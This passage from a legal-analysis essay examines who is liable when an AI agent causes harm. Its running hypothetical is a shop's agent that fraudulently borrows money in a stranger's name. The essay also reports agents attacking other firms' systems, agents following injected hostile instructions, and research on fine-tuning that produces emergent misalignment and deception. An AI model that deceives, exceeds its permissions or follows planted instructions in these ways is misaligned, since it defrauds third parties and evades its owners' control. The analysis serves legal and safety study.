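The comparison with the barrel is imperfect because people know how to keep barrels inside warehouses, while no developer yet knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will never deceive anyone. If careful developers also produce agents that occasionally commit fraud, a single fraud is weak evidence of carelessness. Juries might then hold developers liable just because something went badly wrong, which would bring the doctrine close to strict liability. Ramakrishnan would accept something like this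 for the most egregious behaviour, where the inference of carelessness is strongest.

### Defective products

With a product liability claim, the lender could avoid some of this argument about the developer's conduct, because the claim depends mainly on the product. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023, a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there decided that such platforms were not products. Herbosch thinks courts will probably treat AI agents as products.

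The lender would then have to prove a defect. Under a common test, a design is defective if a safer alternative was feasible and worth its cost. The lender could point to a version of the service that requires approval for loans. This test involves much the same comparison as the Hand formula, so liability would not be very strict in practice.

Other failures are harder to describe as design defects. Ramakrishnan observes that training sets a model's weights by trial and error, and nobody designs them. The developer's mistake may be testing too little or not monitoring how people used the model. A jury told to look for an "alternative design" could miss that mistake, but a jury asked whether the developer took reasonable care would consider it directly.

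Herbosch would instead classify inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, like one cracked bottle in a batch. Manufacturers are liable for such defects no matter how careful they were. On this view, if an agent learned from flawed data that it was acceptable to make money dishonestly, the developer would be strictly liable for any resulting injury or property damage.

Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but an agent's victims are often not its customers. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the manufacturer of fertiliser that someone had turned into a bomb, reasoning that the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. In the shop case, the consumer is the owner, and until the crime was discovered, the owner might have few complaints about an agent that filled the shelves with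 stock.

Product liability also requires a sale or some other distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on internet message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks him. The developer has not sold or distributed the model, so the brother has only a negligence claim. The same problem would arise after many of the 2026 break-ins, since OpenAI was running its agents in its own test when they attacked Hugging Face.

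In the shop case, the deployer did supply the agent to a customer. But the lender's claim would still fail because its loss is purely financial, whether or not the agent counts as a product or was defective.

Directive 2024/2853 settles in EU law that software is a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable as the manufacturer without proof of carelessness, and so can a fine-tuner that substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

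The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Its introductory recitals exclude pure economic loss as an independent ground for compensation. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out the lender if it is a company. The stranger is a natural person, but the $5,000 spent on clearing the record is pure economic loss.

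Both victims would therefore have to rely on the national law of an EU member state, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, partly by presuming a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The EU did not adopt it (Herbosch 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*).

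### Autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars defendants from arguing that they are not to blame because an AI agent acted on its own. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the statute is narrow. It does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to others.

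California's AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the AI agent acted by itself, but the claimant must still show that the defendant did something wrong. Suppose a lender sues the shop owner there over a loan that the agent took out by itself. The owner made no false statement, did not break into a computer and, under the usual rule, owed the lender no duty to prevent purely financial loss, so the owner can win without using the barred defence.

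AB 316 could help a claimant who already has a legal basis to sue. If the agent's chemicals had burned down the lender's office, the agent's owner might have argued that the agent's independent decision broke the link between the owner's carelessness and the fire. The statute should block the simplest form of that argument, but the owner could still use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen the order.

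A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his tickets. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation.

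Moffatt's loss was purely financial, like the lender's. But he was a customer who had asked a company for information on its website, and the tribunal could base a duty of care on that relationship. The lender had no dealings with the shop, and the agent claimed to be somebody else.

Perplexity's web browser includes an Assistant that can buy goods through a user's Amazon account. Amazon withdrew its permission and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. In March 2026, a trial judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using the Assistant on password-protected parts of Amazon's site, finding that users' consent could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to rule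 on AI agents under the Act.

The result depended on how the Assistant works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) reproduces the court's explanation that the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. But it communicates with Amazon from the user's computer. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's servers. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

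That reasoning protected the company that built the agent, even though it does not treat the agent as a separate legal entity. It could leave users worse off, because a court might attribute an agent's access to whoever was using it. The shop owner could still argue that the CFAA requires intentional access and that nobody asked the agent to approach the lender. FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, so the ruling may not survive.

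Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, criticises the ruling for relying on where the software runs, since many agents now run on their provider's computers. The court left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. The provider would normally share the user's permission to enter a site, but would lose it by using the visit for its own projects. This test works well when the agent was acting for either the user or the provider, but in the compute version it may have been acting for neither.

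Gervais and Nay offer a more general answer to the autonomy defence. They distinguish an AI system's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whose conduct its actions legally count as). In their view, courts can attribute an agent's actions to people and companies without making the agent a legal person. As Lee and colleagues summarise the proposal, a court deciding whether to treat those actions as intentional would consider five factors: how far the agent departed from human direction, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where people were using it.

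Several of these factors suggest that the shop's agent committed fraud intentionally, since the owner gave it only a general goal and it worked out for itself how to get the money. But the factors do not determine who should pay. For that, Gervais and Nay rely on existing rules, including an employer's liability for its employees and the statutes on electronic contracts. Employer liability is subject to the scope limit, so the owner could escape it in the compute version. The statutes can bind someone to a contract that their software made for them, but this loan was in the stranger's name.

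### The argument that existing law is enough

Herbosch thinks many scholars exaggerate how much AI disrupts the law. People have long used complicated products and taken risks they could not fully predict. A doctor can be negligent without knowing exactly how a patient will react to a treatment. Developers already have to make reasonably reliable software and tell customers how to use it safely, and AI agents do not make these duties meaningless.

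There is also an economic case for building on the existing rules. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. They can also spread the cost through their prices. But a user who understands a risk and takes it anyway should bear more responsibility. If the deployer had clearly warned the shop owner that the agent might borrow money without permission, and the owner had turned off the approval step, the owner would be the better defendant. If nobody had warned the owner, the developer or deployer would be. Negligence law can distinguish between these cases. A rule that always blamed the same party could not, and it might also discourage firms from releasing imperfect but useful tools.

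In principle, Herbosch would make developers strictly liable for most harm their agents cause to outsiders, with exceptions such as harm from a deployer's informed choice. Existing product liability and negligence rules fall short of that. Herbosch's proposed adjustments include treating poor training as a manufacturing defect and asking, when judging an agent's design, whether a human should have done the job instead. Where an AI system benefits society much more than it benefits its maker or user, insurance schemes could spread some of the losses.

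This convincingly answers the claim that AI agents are too unpredictable to judge under ordinary tort law. The financial loss in the shop case is a different problem. Herbosch acknowledges that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for such losses and that product liability consistently excludes them, but says little more because AI does not change which kinds of harm the law recognises.

That position is defensible. The lender's business is deciding whom to trust with money, and it can check applicants' identities, charge enough interest to cover occasional fraud, and spread the losses over thousands of loans. If a careless printing firm had made it easier for a human to forge the application, the lender would normally have no negligence claim against the printer either. On this view, the law has no gap, because businesses are meant to manage most of their own financial risks.

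The argument is less persuasive for the stranger, who could not refuse the loan or charge interest on it. It also assumes that the lender can still sue the forger. An AI agent cannot be sued, so the rule on financial loss, which used to protect only people other than the forger, now protects everyone involved.

Herbosch also limits the argument to "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks and causes readily identifiable kinds of harm, and accepts that more general systems could cause unforeseeable kinds of harm. An agent that runs an entire shop and may look for loans or computing capacity already fits the description of "weak" AI poorly. In the later article, Herbosch says that rapid progress may require more fundamental reforms and more attention to the agent's own behaviour.

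Ramakrishnan's proposals already give the agent's behaviour that attention within negligence law. If courts adopted them, Herbosch's account of what developers and users should foresee and prevent would help decide the lender's case. Until then, most courts would probably dismiss the lender's negligence claim before considering how careful anyone had been.

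## How responsibility disperses among developers, fine-tuners and users

Even if a court accepted that the people who build and run AI agents owe strangers a duty to guard against fraud, the lender would still have to show who had been careless and that their carelessness led to the loan. The shop owner might blame the developer's model, the developer might blame the fine-tuner's training data, and the fine-tuner might blame the deployer for giving the agent a payment account, and all of them could be partly right.

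Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the results. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility and preferred to judge each official separately. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, asks whether a person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

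Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996. Teams build software from modules that other people wrote, and the software depends on other programs and on hardware that can also fail. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to machine learning. A company often starts from a model that another company trained. That model is itself the work of many hands, and its makers may not know what anyone will use it for.

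The lender faces three difficulties. Nobody may be able to show which stage of the agent's development caused the fraud, nobody may have known enough to foresee it, and everyone may have acted reasonably even though their combined actions were dangerous.

### Finding the cause

Parties other than developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users also shape an agent. A data supplier may have sold the fine-tuner its examples, a testing company may have checked the model for dishonesty, and a tool provider may have written the connection to the shop's bank. Outsiders can interfere too. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes agents that followed hostile instructions in a document that outsiders could edit, and then attacked other agents. If the shop's agent had read a web page with hidden instructions to borrow money, the fraud might have little to do with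 the agent's training.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can unexpectedly cause broad misconduct, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

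*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with openly available weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked the copies to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

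GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose by 13 percentage points on this test and by 23 points on a separate test of deception. But only two of the 12 open models became significantly worse in both training runs, and three others in just one. The effect was strongest in the largest models, while the smallest hardly changed. A fine-tuner could therefore use the same data on two models and get one dangerous agent and one harmless one. The choice of data also matters, because all 12 models became worse after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice.

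The developer's earlier work seems to make some difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how it would behave afterward. But better original training may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which it appeared with all four kinds of original training data tested, including the one that had produced the best-behaved model.

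Domingues and colleagues ran broader controls, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets and testing them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies showed almost no emergent misalignment. This suggests that the bad answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning in general. However, the team trained each combination only once, and results in this field can depend on small details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but much of the apparent cure came from differences in response length.

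### From experiments to one loan

These experiments show that fine-tuning can cause broad misconduct, but not that it caused the shop's agent to apply for this loan. Similarly, when someone blames a chemical for an illness in court, evidence that the chemical can cause the disease does not prove that it made this person ill. The experiments also tested only what models wrote in response to prompts, whereas the shop's agent applied for a loan.

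Rerunning the agent's decision many times with both the original model and the fine-tuned one would provide better evidence. Suppose the original model committed fraud in 1% of runs and the fine-tuned one in 5%. Roughly four in five of the fine-tuned model's frauds would then be due to the fine-tuning. If the rate had risen only from 1% to 1.5%, the share would be one in three, and the lender would struggle to prove that the fine-tuning was more likely than not the cause.

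The lender could not run this test without both versions of the model and the deployer's software. Open release of the original would supply only one of these. Without all three, the kind of misconduct might offer a clue to its cause. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice made directly harmful recommendations.

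*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. A susceptible model, flawed training data and a payment tool with no approval step could form such a set. The developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer would then each have contributed a cause, and the lender would not have to find the most important one.

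Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. A cloud host that rented computers to the deployer might argue that a competitor would have taken the business, but every host could say this, and then none would be responsible. Renting out computers still does not make the host liable, because it is not careless in itself. In the compute version, the host may have received the lender's money, but a seller can normally keep a payment it accepted in good faith for something it supplied.

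### Knowing enough to foresee it

Even if the lender can trace the cause, each party may say it had no reason to expect fraud. The developer might know from its tests that the model tends to rationalise bad behaviour, while the deployer knows that the agent can reach lenders' websites and the owner knows that the shop is short of cash. Someone who knew all three facts might have expected trouble, but no party knew all three.

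Ignorance is a poor excuse if it results from carelessness. For Thompson, as in negligence law, it is enough that someone should have expected mistakes of the general kind that occurred. Before 2025, a fine-tuner could hardly have expected that training a model on insecure code would make it less honest about money. Since the work on emergent misalignment, a professional fine-tuner has had good reason to test for such effects.

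Some precautions seem to reduce misalignment with little loss of performance. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of open models at intervals while training them on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. They could not inspect intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with smaller adjustments removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of its performance on the task. A fine-tuner who never considered these steps might look careless. But when models were trained on medical advice, stopping early could not prevent misalignment without losing more than a tenth of what the model had learned.

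Testing can also give false reassurance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites research on three ways to reduce the problem. All three made misconduct less common, but the remaining misconduct appeared only in particular contexts. A testing company might therefore approve a model that behaves well in standard tests but commits fraud when a shop runs out of cash.

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) proposes a duty to report problems that a party notices but cannot fix. The developer would tell the deployer about the model's rationalising, and the deployer could then decide whether to let the agent borrow. This would help when one party has a warning that another needs, but not if the danger became visible only once all the parts were working together.

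### When every part seems reasonable

Suppose the developer tests the model thoroughly as a chatbot, and the fine-tuner trains it to be persistent with slow suppliers. The deployer adds a payment tool for routine bills, and the owner asks for a profitable shop. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but together they produce an agent that keeps looking for money after an honest assistant would have given up.

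In a similar case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Leaving the internet connection open was a mistake, but that mistake did so much damage partly because someone had innocently given the target that name.

A court might decide that the deployer should have tested the finished agent, since it assembled the parts. Cooper and colleagues find it hard to separate a component maker's duty to state the limits of proper use from the duty of whoever uses the component to check that it is suitable. If the developer had warned that the model was unsafe with payment tools, the deployer would look careless. A developer that had described the model as suitable for any business task should bear more of the blame.

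Thompson would settle this in advance by making particular people responsible for the design of the whole system. They would need to be independent and know the system well, but the people who know it best often work for the company that built it. Even if they did their job carefully, they could miss a dangerous combination.

If nobody was careless, it is fair to ask why anyone should compensate the lender. Custers and colleagues point out that when lightning strikes someone, there is usually nobody to sue, and few people would call this a gap in the law. They distinguish this from a drone crashing into a bystander, because somebody created the danger by choosing to fly the drone. The shop's agent is more like the drone, but under negligence law people do not have to pay merely for creating a risk.

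### Agents that use other agents

The number of parties can grow while an agent is running. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan describes systems in which one agent splits a request among specialist agents, often from different companies. The shop's agent might ask a finance agent to raise $90,000, and the finance agent might ask a third agent to fill in the application. No human chose this combination, and the shop owner may not know that the other two agents exist.

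Many agents also worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran them all, so it was clear which company was responsible for them. With three companies, the lender might not be able to prove deceit. The finance agent might know that the name was false but never contact the lender, while the third agent might make the false statement honestly believing it. A court would have to combine one agent's knowledge with another's statement to find that anyone had committed fraud.

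Existing rules fit such chains poorly. Product liability has rules for component parts, but Srinivasan notes that these assume somebody chose the components before the product went into use. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that an owner who picks an unsuitable first agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks others, they think negligent supervision is the more likely claim, but few shop owners could supervise agents they didn't know about.

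Srinivasan objects that California's AB 316 does not say which company loses the autonomy defence when several companies' agents interact. The statute's wording seems broad enough to cover all of them, but each could still argue that another company's agent caused the harm. Srinivasan would require a log every time one agent hands work to another, and a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer. Technical standards for such logs are already appearing, but Srinivasan argues that the law should also require companies to use them.

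### Why sharing the loss weakens incentives

Dividing responsibility can also make fraud more likely. Suppose again that the risk of the $90,000 loss is 6%, and that the developer, the deployer and the shop owner can each cut that risk by two percentage points for $1,000. Each precaution saves $1,800 in expected losses, so all three are worth taking. But a party that expects to pay only a third of any loss saves just $600 by spending $1,000.

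The table shows one party's expected cost if the three always split the loss equally.

| Others who take their precaution | Cost without this party's precaution | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $2,200 |
| One | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Both | $600 | $1,000 |

Each party saves $400 by doing nothing, whatever the others do. But if they all do nothing, each has an expected cost of $1,800, compared with $1,000 if they all take care.

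The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982, looking at teams that share what they produce. A member who works harder does all of the extra work but receives only part of the benefit. If the members' shares must add up to exactly what the team produces, no division gives everyone the right incentive. In the example, a precaution is worthwhile for a party only if it expects to bear more than about 56% of the loss. At most one of the three can bear that much if their shares add up to $90,000. Holmström's solution was to let the penalties add up to more than the loss, with the surplus going to someone outside the team.

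Negligence law can avoid the problem if it works perfectly, because only careless parties then share the loss. If all three are careless, the risk is 6% and each bears a third of the expected loss, or $1,800. If only one is careless, the risk is 2% and it bears the whole expected loss, which is also $1,800. Taking the $1,000 precaution is therefore always cheaper. But this depends on courts finding out who was careless. If a careless party has only an even chance of being caught, and never pays more than its own share, the precaution saves it only $900, which is less than the precaution costs.

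### Contracts that shift the loss

The parties could agree beforehand that each will take its precaution, which would leave all of them better off. Gabison and Xian explain that developers may resist liability because they cannot predict how customers will use their agents. Economic theory suggests letting the parties divide risk by contract, but Gabison and Xian add that courts and legislators must first make clear who is liable for what.

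Contracts may also assign liability more by bargaining power than by control over the risk. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, argues that companies deploying AI systems often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little bargaining power. A small shop has even less, and will probably have to accept the deployer's standard terms or go without the service. Cooper and colleagues describe how software companies deny responsibility for their products through terms that customers accept with a click.

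Such terms do not bind the lender, who never agreed to them, but they can determine who finally bears the loss. Suppose the shop owner has promised to reimburse the developer and the deployer for anything they have to pay. An owner who can afford the whole $90,000 will take their own $1,000 precaution, because it cuts their expected loss by $1,800. The developer and the deployer have no financial reason to take theirs, so the risk falls only from 6% to 4%. An owner with only $30,000 would spend it all on their own third of the loss and have nothing left to reimburse the others.

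Terms can also stop an owner who has paid the lender from recovering part of the money from the developer. Even without such terms, the owner might not try. Custers and colleagues observe that an airline that compensates passengers after an accident can sue whoever really caused it, but rarely does, because the lawsuit is expensive and can damage important business relationships.

This may leave the wrong party paying. Custers and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The shop owner is an obvious candidate because only the owner told the agent to make money for the shop.

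### Overlapping control

The lender can still have someone to sue when several parties share control. Custers and colleagues argue that no party controls a complex technology completely, but many have some control, and their responsibilities can overlap. The developer could have tested for fraud, the fine-tuner could have checked its copies during training, and the deployer could have required approval for loans. If all three were careless, the lender should be able to sue all of them, especially under a rule such as joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of them.

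Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply to Thompson that people too readily conclude that individual responsibility falls short when several people act together. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm through reused models a solvable technical problem. Thompson also thinks we can hold individuals responsible much more often than we do, but adds that an organisation can cause more harm than its members' individual faults would explain.

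Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could presume everyone involved liable unless they prove they owed no duty of care. The lender's negligence claim would probably fail today because the lender could not establish that duty, but under this presumption it would no longer have to. The defendants, who hold most of the records, would have to explain their own part.

The presumption would also apply to parties that contributed very little. A data supplier that sold ordinary bookkeeping examples would have to hire lawyers to show that it owed the lender nothing. Cheong and colleagues warn against penalising participants with little practical control, and Custers and colleagues accept that their approach may discourage innovation. A legislature could limit the presumption to parties that had a realistic way to prevent the fraud. The presumption would then probably cover the deployer, which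 could have blocked the loan, but not the data supplier or the cloud host.

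## Liability attached to the activity instead of the careless act

A party facing such a presumption could still avoid liability by proving that it owed the lender no duty of care. Some older rules make a party liable even if it did nothing wrong. If someone's pet tiger bites a neighbour, for example, the owner has to pay however strong the cage was. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should apply the same kind of rule to creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands.

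Activity-based liability makes the people who carry on an activity pay for its characteristic harm, without proof of whose act was wrongful. The term covers a family of rules and proposals, and no court applies a doctrine of that name. Even the established rules do not follow a single principle. Simons (2009) points out in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that the Restatement describes strict liability as a range of specific doctrines. These include separate rules for wild animals, straying livestock and abnormally dangerous activities.

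### What the lender would not have to prove

Suppose a statute made anyone who deploys an AI agent with access to money liable for any fraud the agent commits. The lender would have to show that this agent made the false application and that the money was gone. The deployer would be liable whether the agent borrowed to buy stock or computing capacity, because both loans came from the same activity. The agent's lack of assets would not matter, since the claim would be against the deployer. The lender would not have to prove whether the fraud began in the original training, the fine-tuning or the missing approval step.

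Strict liability would also spare the lender from having to prove, as negligence requires, that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. If the developer skipped a test, a lender suing for negligence has to show that the test would have revealed the tendency to commit fraud and that the developer would then have acted on the result. Gabriel Weil has argued that this will be very hard to show because models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescribed drug, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. A lender might therefore recover without strict liability, but only with strong evidence of carelessness.

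If the statute covered only "characteristic" harm, the agent's purpose could matter again, since the deployer could deny that the agent's borrowing money to stay switched on was characteristic of its business. A statute covering "any fraud by the agent" would avoid this argument.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

No such statute exists, so a claimant would probably begin with section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. According to *Strict Liability*, a class handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, section 20 makes anyone who carries on an activity strictly liable for the physical harm it causes if the activity meets two conditions. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

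In the handout's example, a farmer burns off the straw on much of a 50-acre farm. Even with all reasonable precautions, fires like this escape about 10% of the time and can do the neighbours substantial damage. If a court decided that such burning was uncommon, a neighbour would only have to prove that the farmer's fire caused the damage.

Section 20 doesn't help the lender because it covers only "physical harm", which means bodily injury or damage to land or tangible property. The phrase appears in both parts of the rule, so a risk of fraud doesn't count towards making an activity abnormally dangerous, and a fraud victim cannot recover even if the activity is abnormally dangerous for another reason, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

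Most courts still use an older test from the Restatement (Second), which *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies to AI. A court weighs six factors: how high the risk is, how serious the likely harm is, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. Courts usually consider reasonable care first, because negligence law can deal with a risk that care would remove.

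Henson applies the test to software that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. Black patients had historically spent less on health care, so the software passed over many who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Henson concludes that using the software may be an abnormally dangerous activity. The example is not strong, because a risk that better design can mostly remove looks like a case for negligence. Researchers and the manufacturer reduced the measured bias by 84% by making the software predict health as well as cost. Henson answers that 16% of the bias remained, and that correcting one bias may create others nobody has noticed.

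Even if Henson is right about hospitals, the argument doesn't cover the shop case, because Henson limits it to injuries to people, land and personal property.

### Enterprise liability and related proposals

Enterprise liability is the idea that a business that profits from a risk should pay for the accidents characteristic of that risk and spread the cost among those who benefit. *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) relates it to the common law's existing strict liability rules. The business as a whole is liable, and the victim has to connect the harm to a typical risk of that business. Judge Friendly reasoned in much this way when he made the US government pay for the damage the drunken seaman did to the drydock. But the idea mostly explains and justifies other rules, and a victim cannot usually sue on it alone.

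Liability attached to the activity need not be limited to physical loss. Employers already pay for purely financial losses when their employees defraud people, as the solicitors' firm did when its clerk took Emily Lloyd's cottages. But the clerk was a person who could commit deceit. Before applying the same rule to an AI agent, a court would have to treat the agent's false statement as if a person had made it.

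Vladeck proposes a version for driverless cars, called common enterprise liability. If nobody can trace an accident to one firm's fault, the firms that designed, built and programmed the car would be strictly liable together. The victim would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not which firm's work had failed. US courts use a similar idea in consumer-protection cases, where they hold closely connected companies liable for one another's deception. The parties behind the shop's agent are less closely connected. The fine-tuner may have downloaded the model without ever speaking to its developer, so it is hard to call the two a common enterprise. Vladeck's proposal is also designed for physical accidents, so a court would have to extend it to cover a bad loan.

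*Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, 2021) proposes a different liability rule for each of three kinds of risk. When a software agent makes its own decisions, whoever uses it would be vicariously liable for the wrongful ones. When a human and a machine work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise behind them would be liable for what they do together. When many systems interact and nobody can identify a responsible party, a collective fund would pay.

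The shop's agent fits the rule for independent software agents best. That rule could cover the lender's loss if the agent's lie counted as deceit, but it could revive the dispute about purpose if it covered only decisions made in the course of the task. The fund is meant for cases more like a chain of agents that hire one another, with no human choosing the combination. A victim claiming from the fund would have to prove very little about anyone's conduct, but the legislature would have to say whether the fund paid for financial losses.

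Under any of these proposals, the lender can recover only if a court treats the agent's conduct as deceit or a legislature adds fraud losses to the list. There is a reasonable case for adding them. Judge Cardozo refused to make careless accountants pay because they could have owed any amount to anyone. If a rule covered only people the agent itself defrauded, the claimants would be identifiable and each claim would roughly equal what the agent took.

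### How much of an activity is too much

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care is not liable, however many miles they drive. But every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk, even with a careful driver. Careful drivers do not pay for that risk, so they have no financial reason to consider it, and some will drive when they have little need to. Strict liability makes them pay for accidents they could not reasonably have avoided, so they consider both how carefully to drive and how much.

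Now suppose a deployer is deciding whether to supply its agent to one more shop. The deployment would bring in $3,000, and reasonable care would cost $1,000. Even with that care, there is a 3% risk of a $90,000 loss, an expected cost of $2,700. Under negligence law, a careful deployer would pay none of that loss, so it would expect a $2,000 profit and go ahead. Society would lose $700 on average, because the care and the expected loss together cost $3,700. Under strict liability, the deployer would bear that $700 loss itself and turn the shop down.

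It could also raise the agent's price. Shavell describes taxi firms that add the expected cost of injuring pedestrians to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. A shop owner who valued the agent highly would still pay, and the deployment would then be worth its risk. Owners with little use for the agent would do without it.

A court could in theory call the extra deployment careless. Shavell explains that courts seldom make this kind of judgment because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. The same problem affects anything else courts leave out of the standard of care, such as how much a firm spends on safety research. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) relies on this point. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, and negligence law requires developers to take only well-established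 precautions. A strictly liable developer would save money by inventing better precautions.

Weil also observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can also fault the decision to undertake an activity at all. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could likewise find a developer negligent for releasing a model whose dangerous behaviour the developer could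 neither predict nor prevent.

That answer works well where a model should never have been released to anyone, but less well for Shavell's problem, which is about how much of an activity someone does. A jury seems unlikely to decide that a deployer was right to supply its agent to 600 shops but careless to supply it to one more.

### The lender's own decisions

The lender also affects the risk by choosing how many loans to make to people it has never met, although the example assumes that only the deployer can change it. Shavell shows that no rule based on the loss and on how carefully the two sides behaved can give both of them the right incentives. Each would have to bear the whole $90,000 loss, which is impossible if the lender receives whatever the deployer pays.

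A court therefore has to choose whose activity it most wants to limit. Shavell suggests that this explains why strict liability already applies in some areas. Keeping a tiger is unusual and risky, while the neighbour is only going about normal life. The stranger in the shop case is like the neighbour, having done nothing except own a name. The lender is different because it might make too many anonymous online loans if it were sure of compensation. A court could reduce the lender's award for failing to check identities, but a lender that checked properly would still have no reason to lend less. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for the stranger's $5,000 than for the lender's $90,000.

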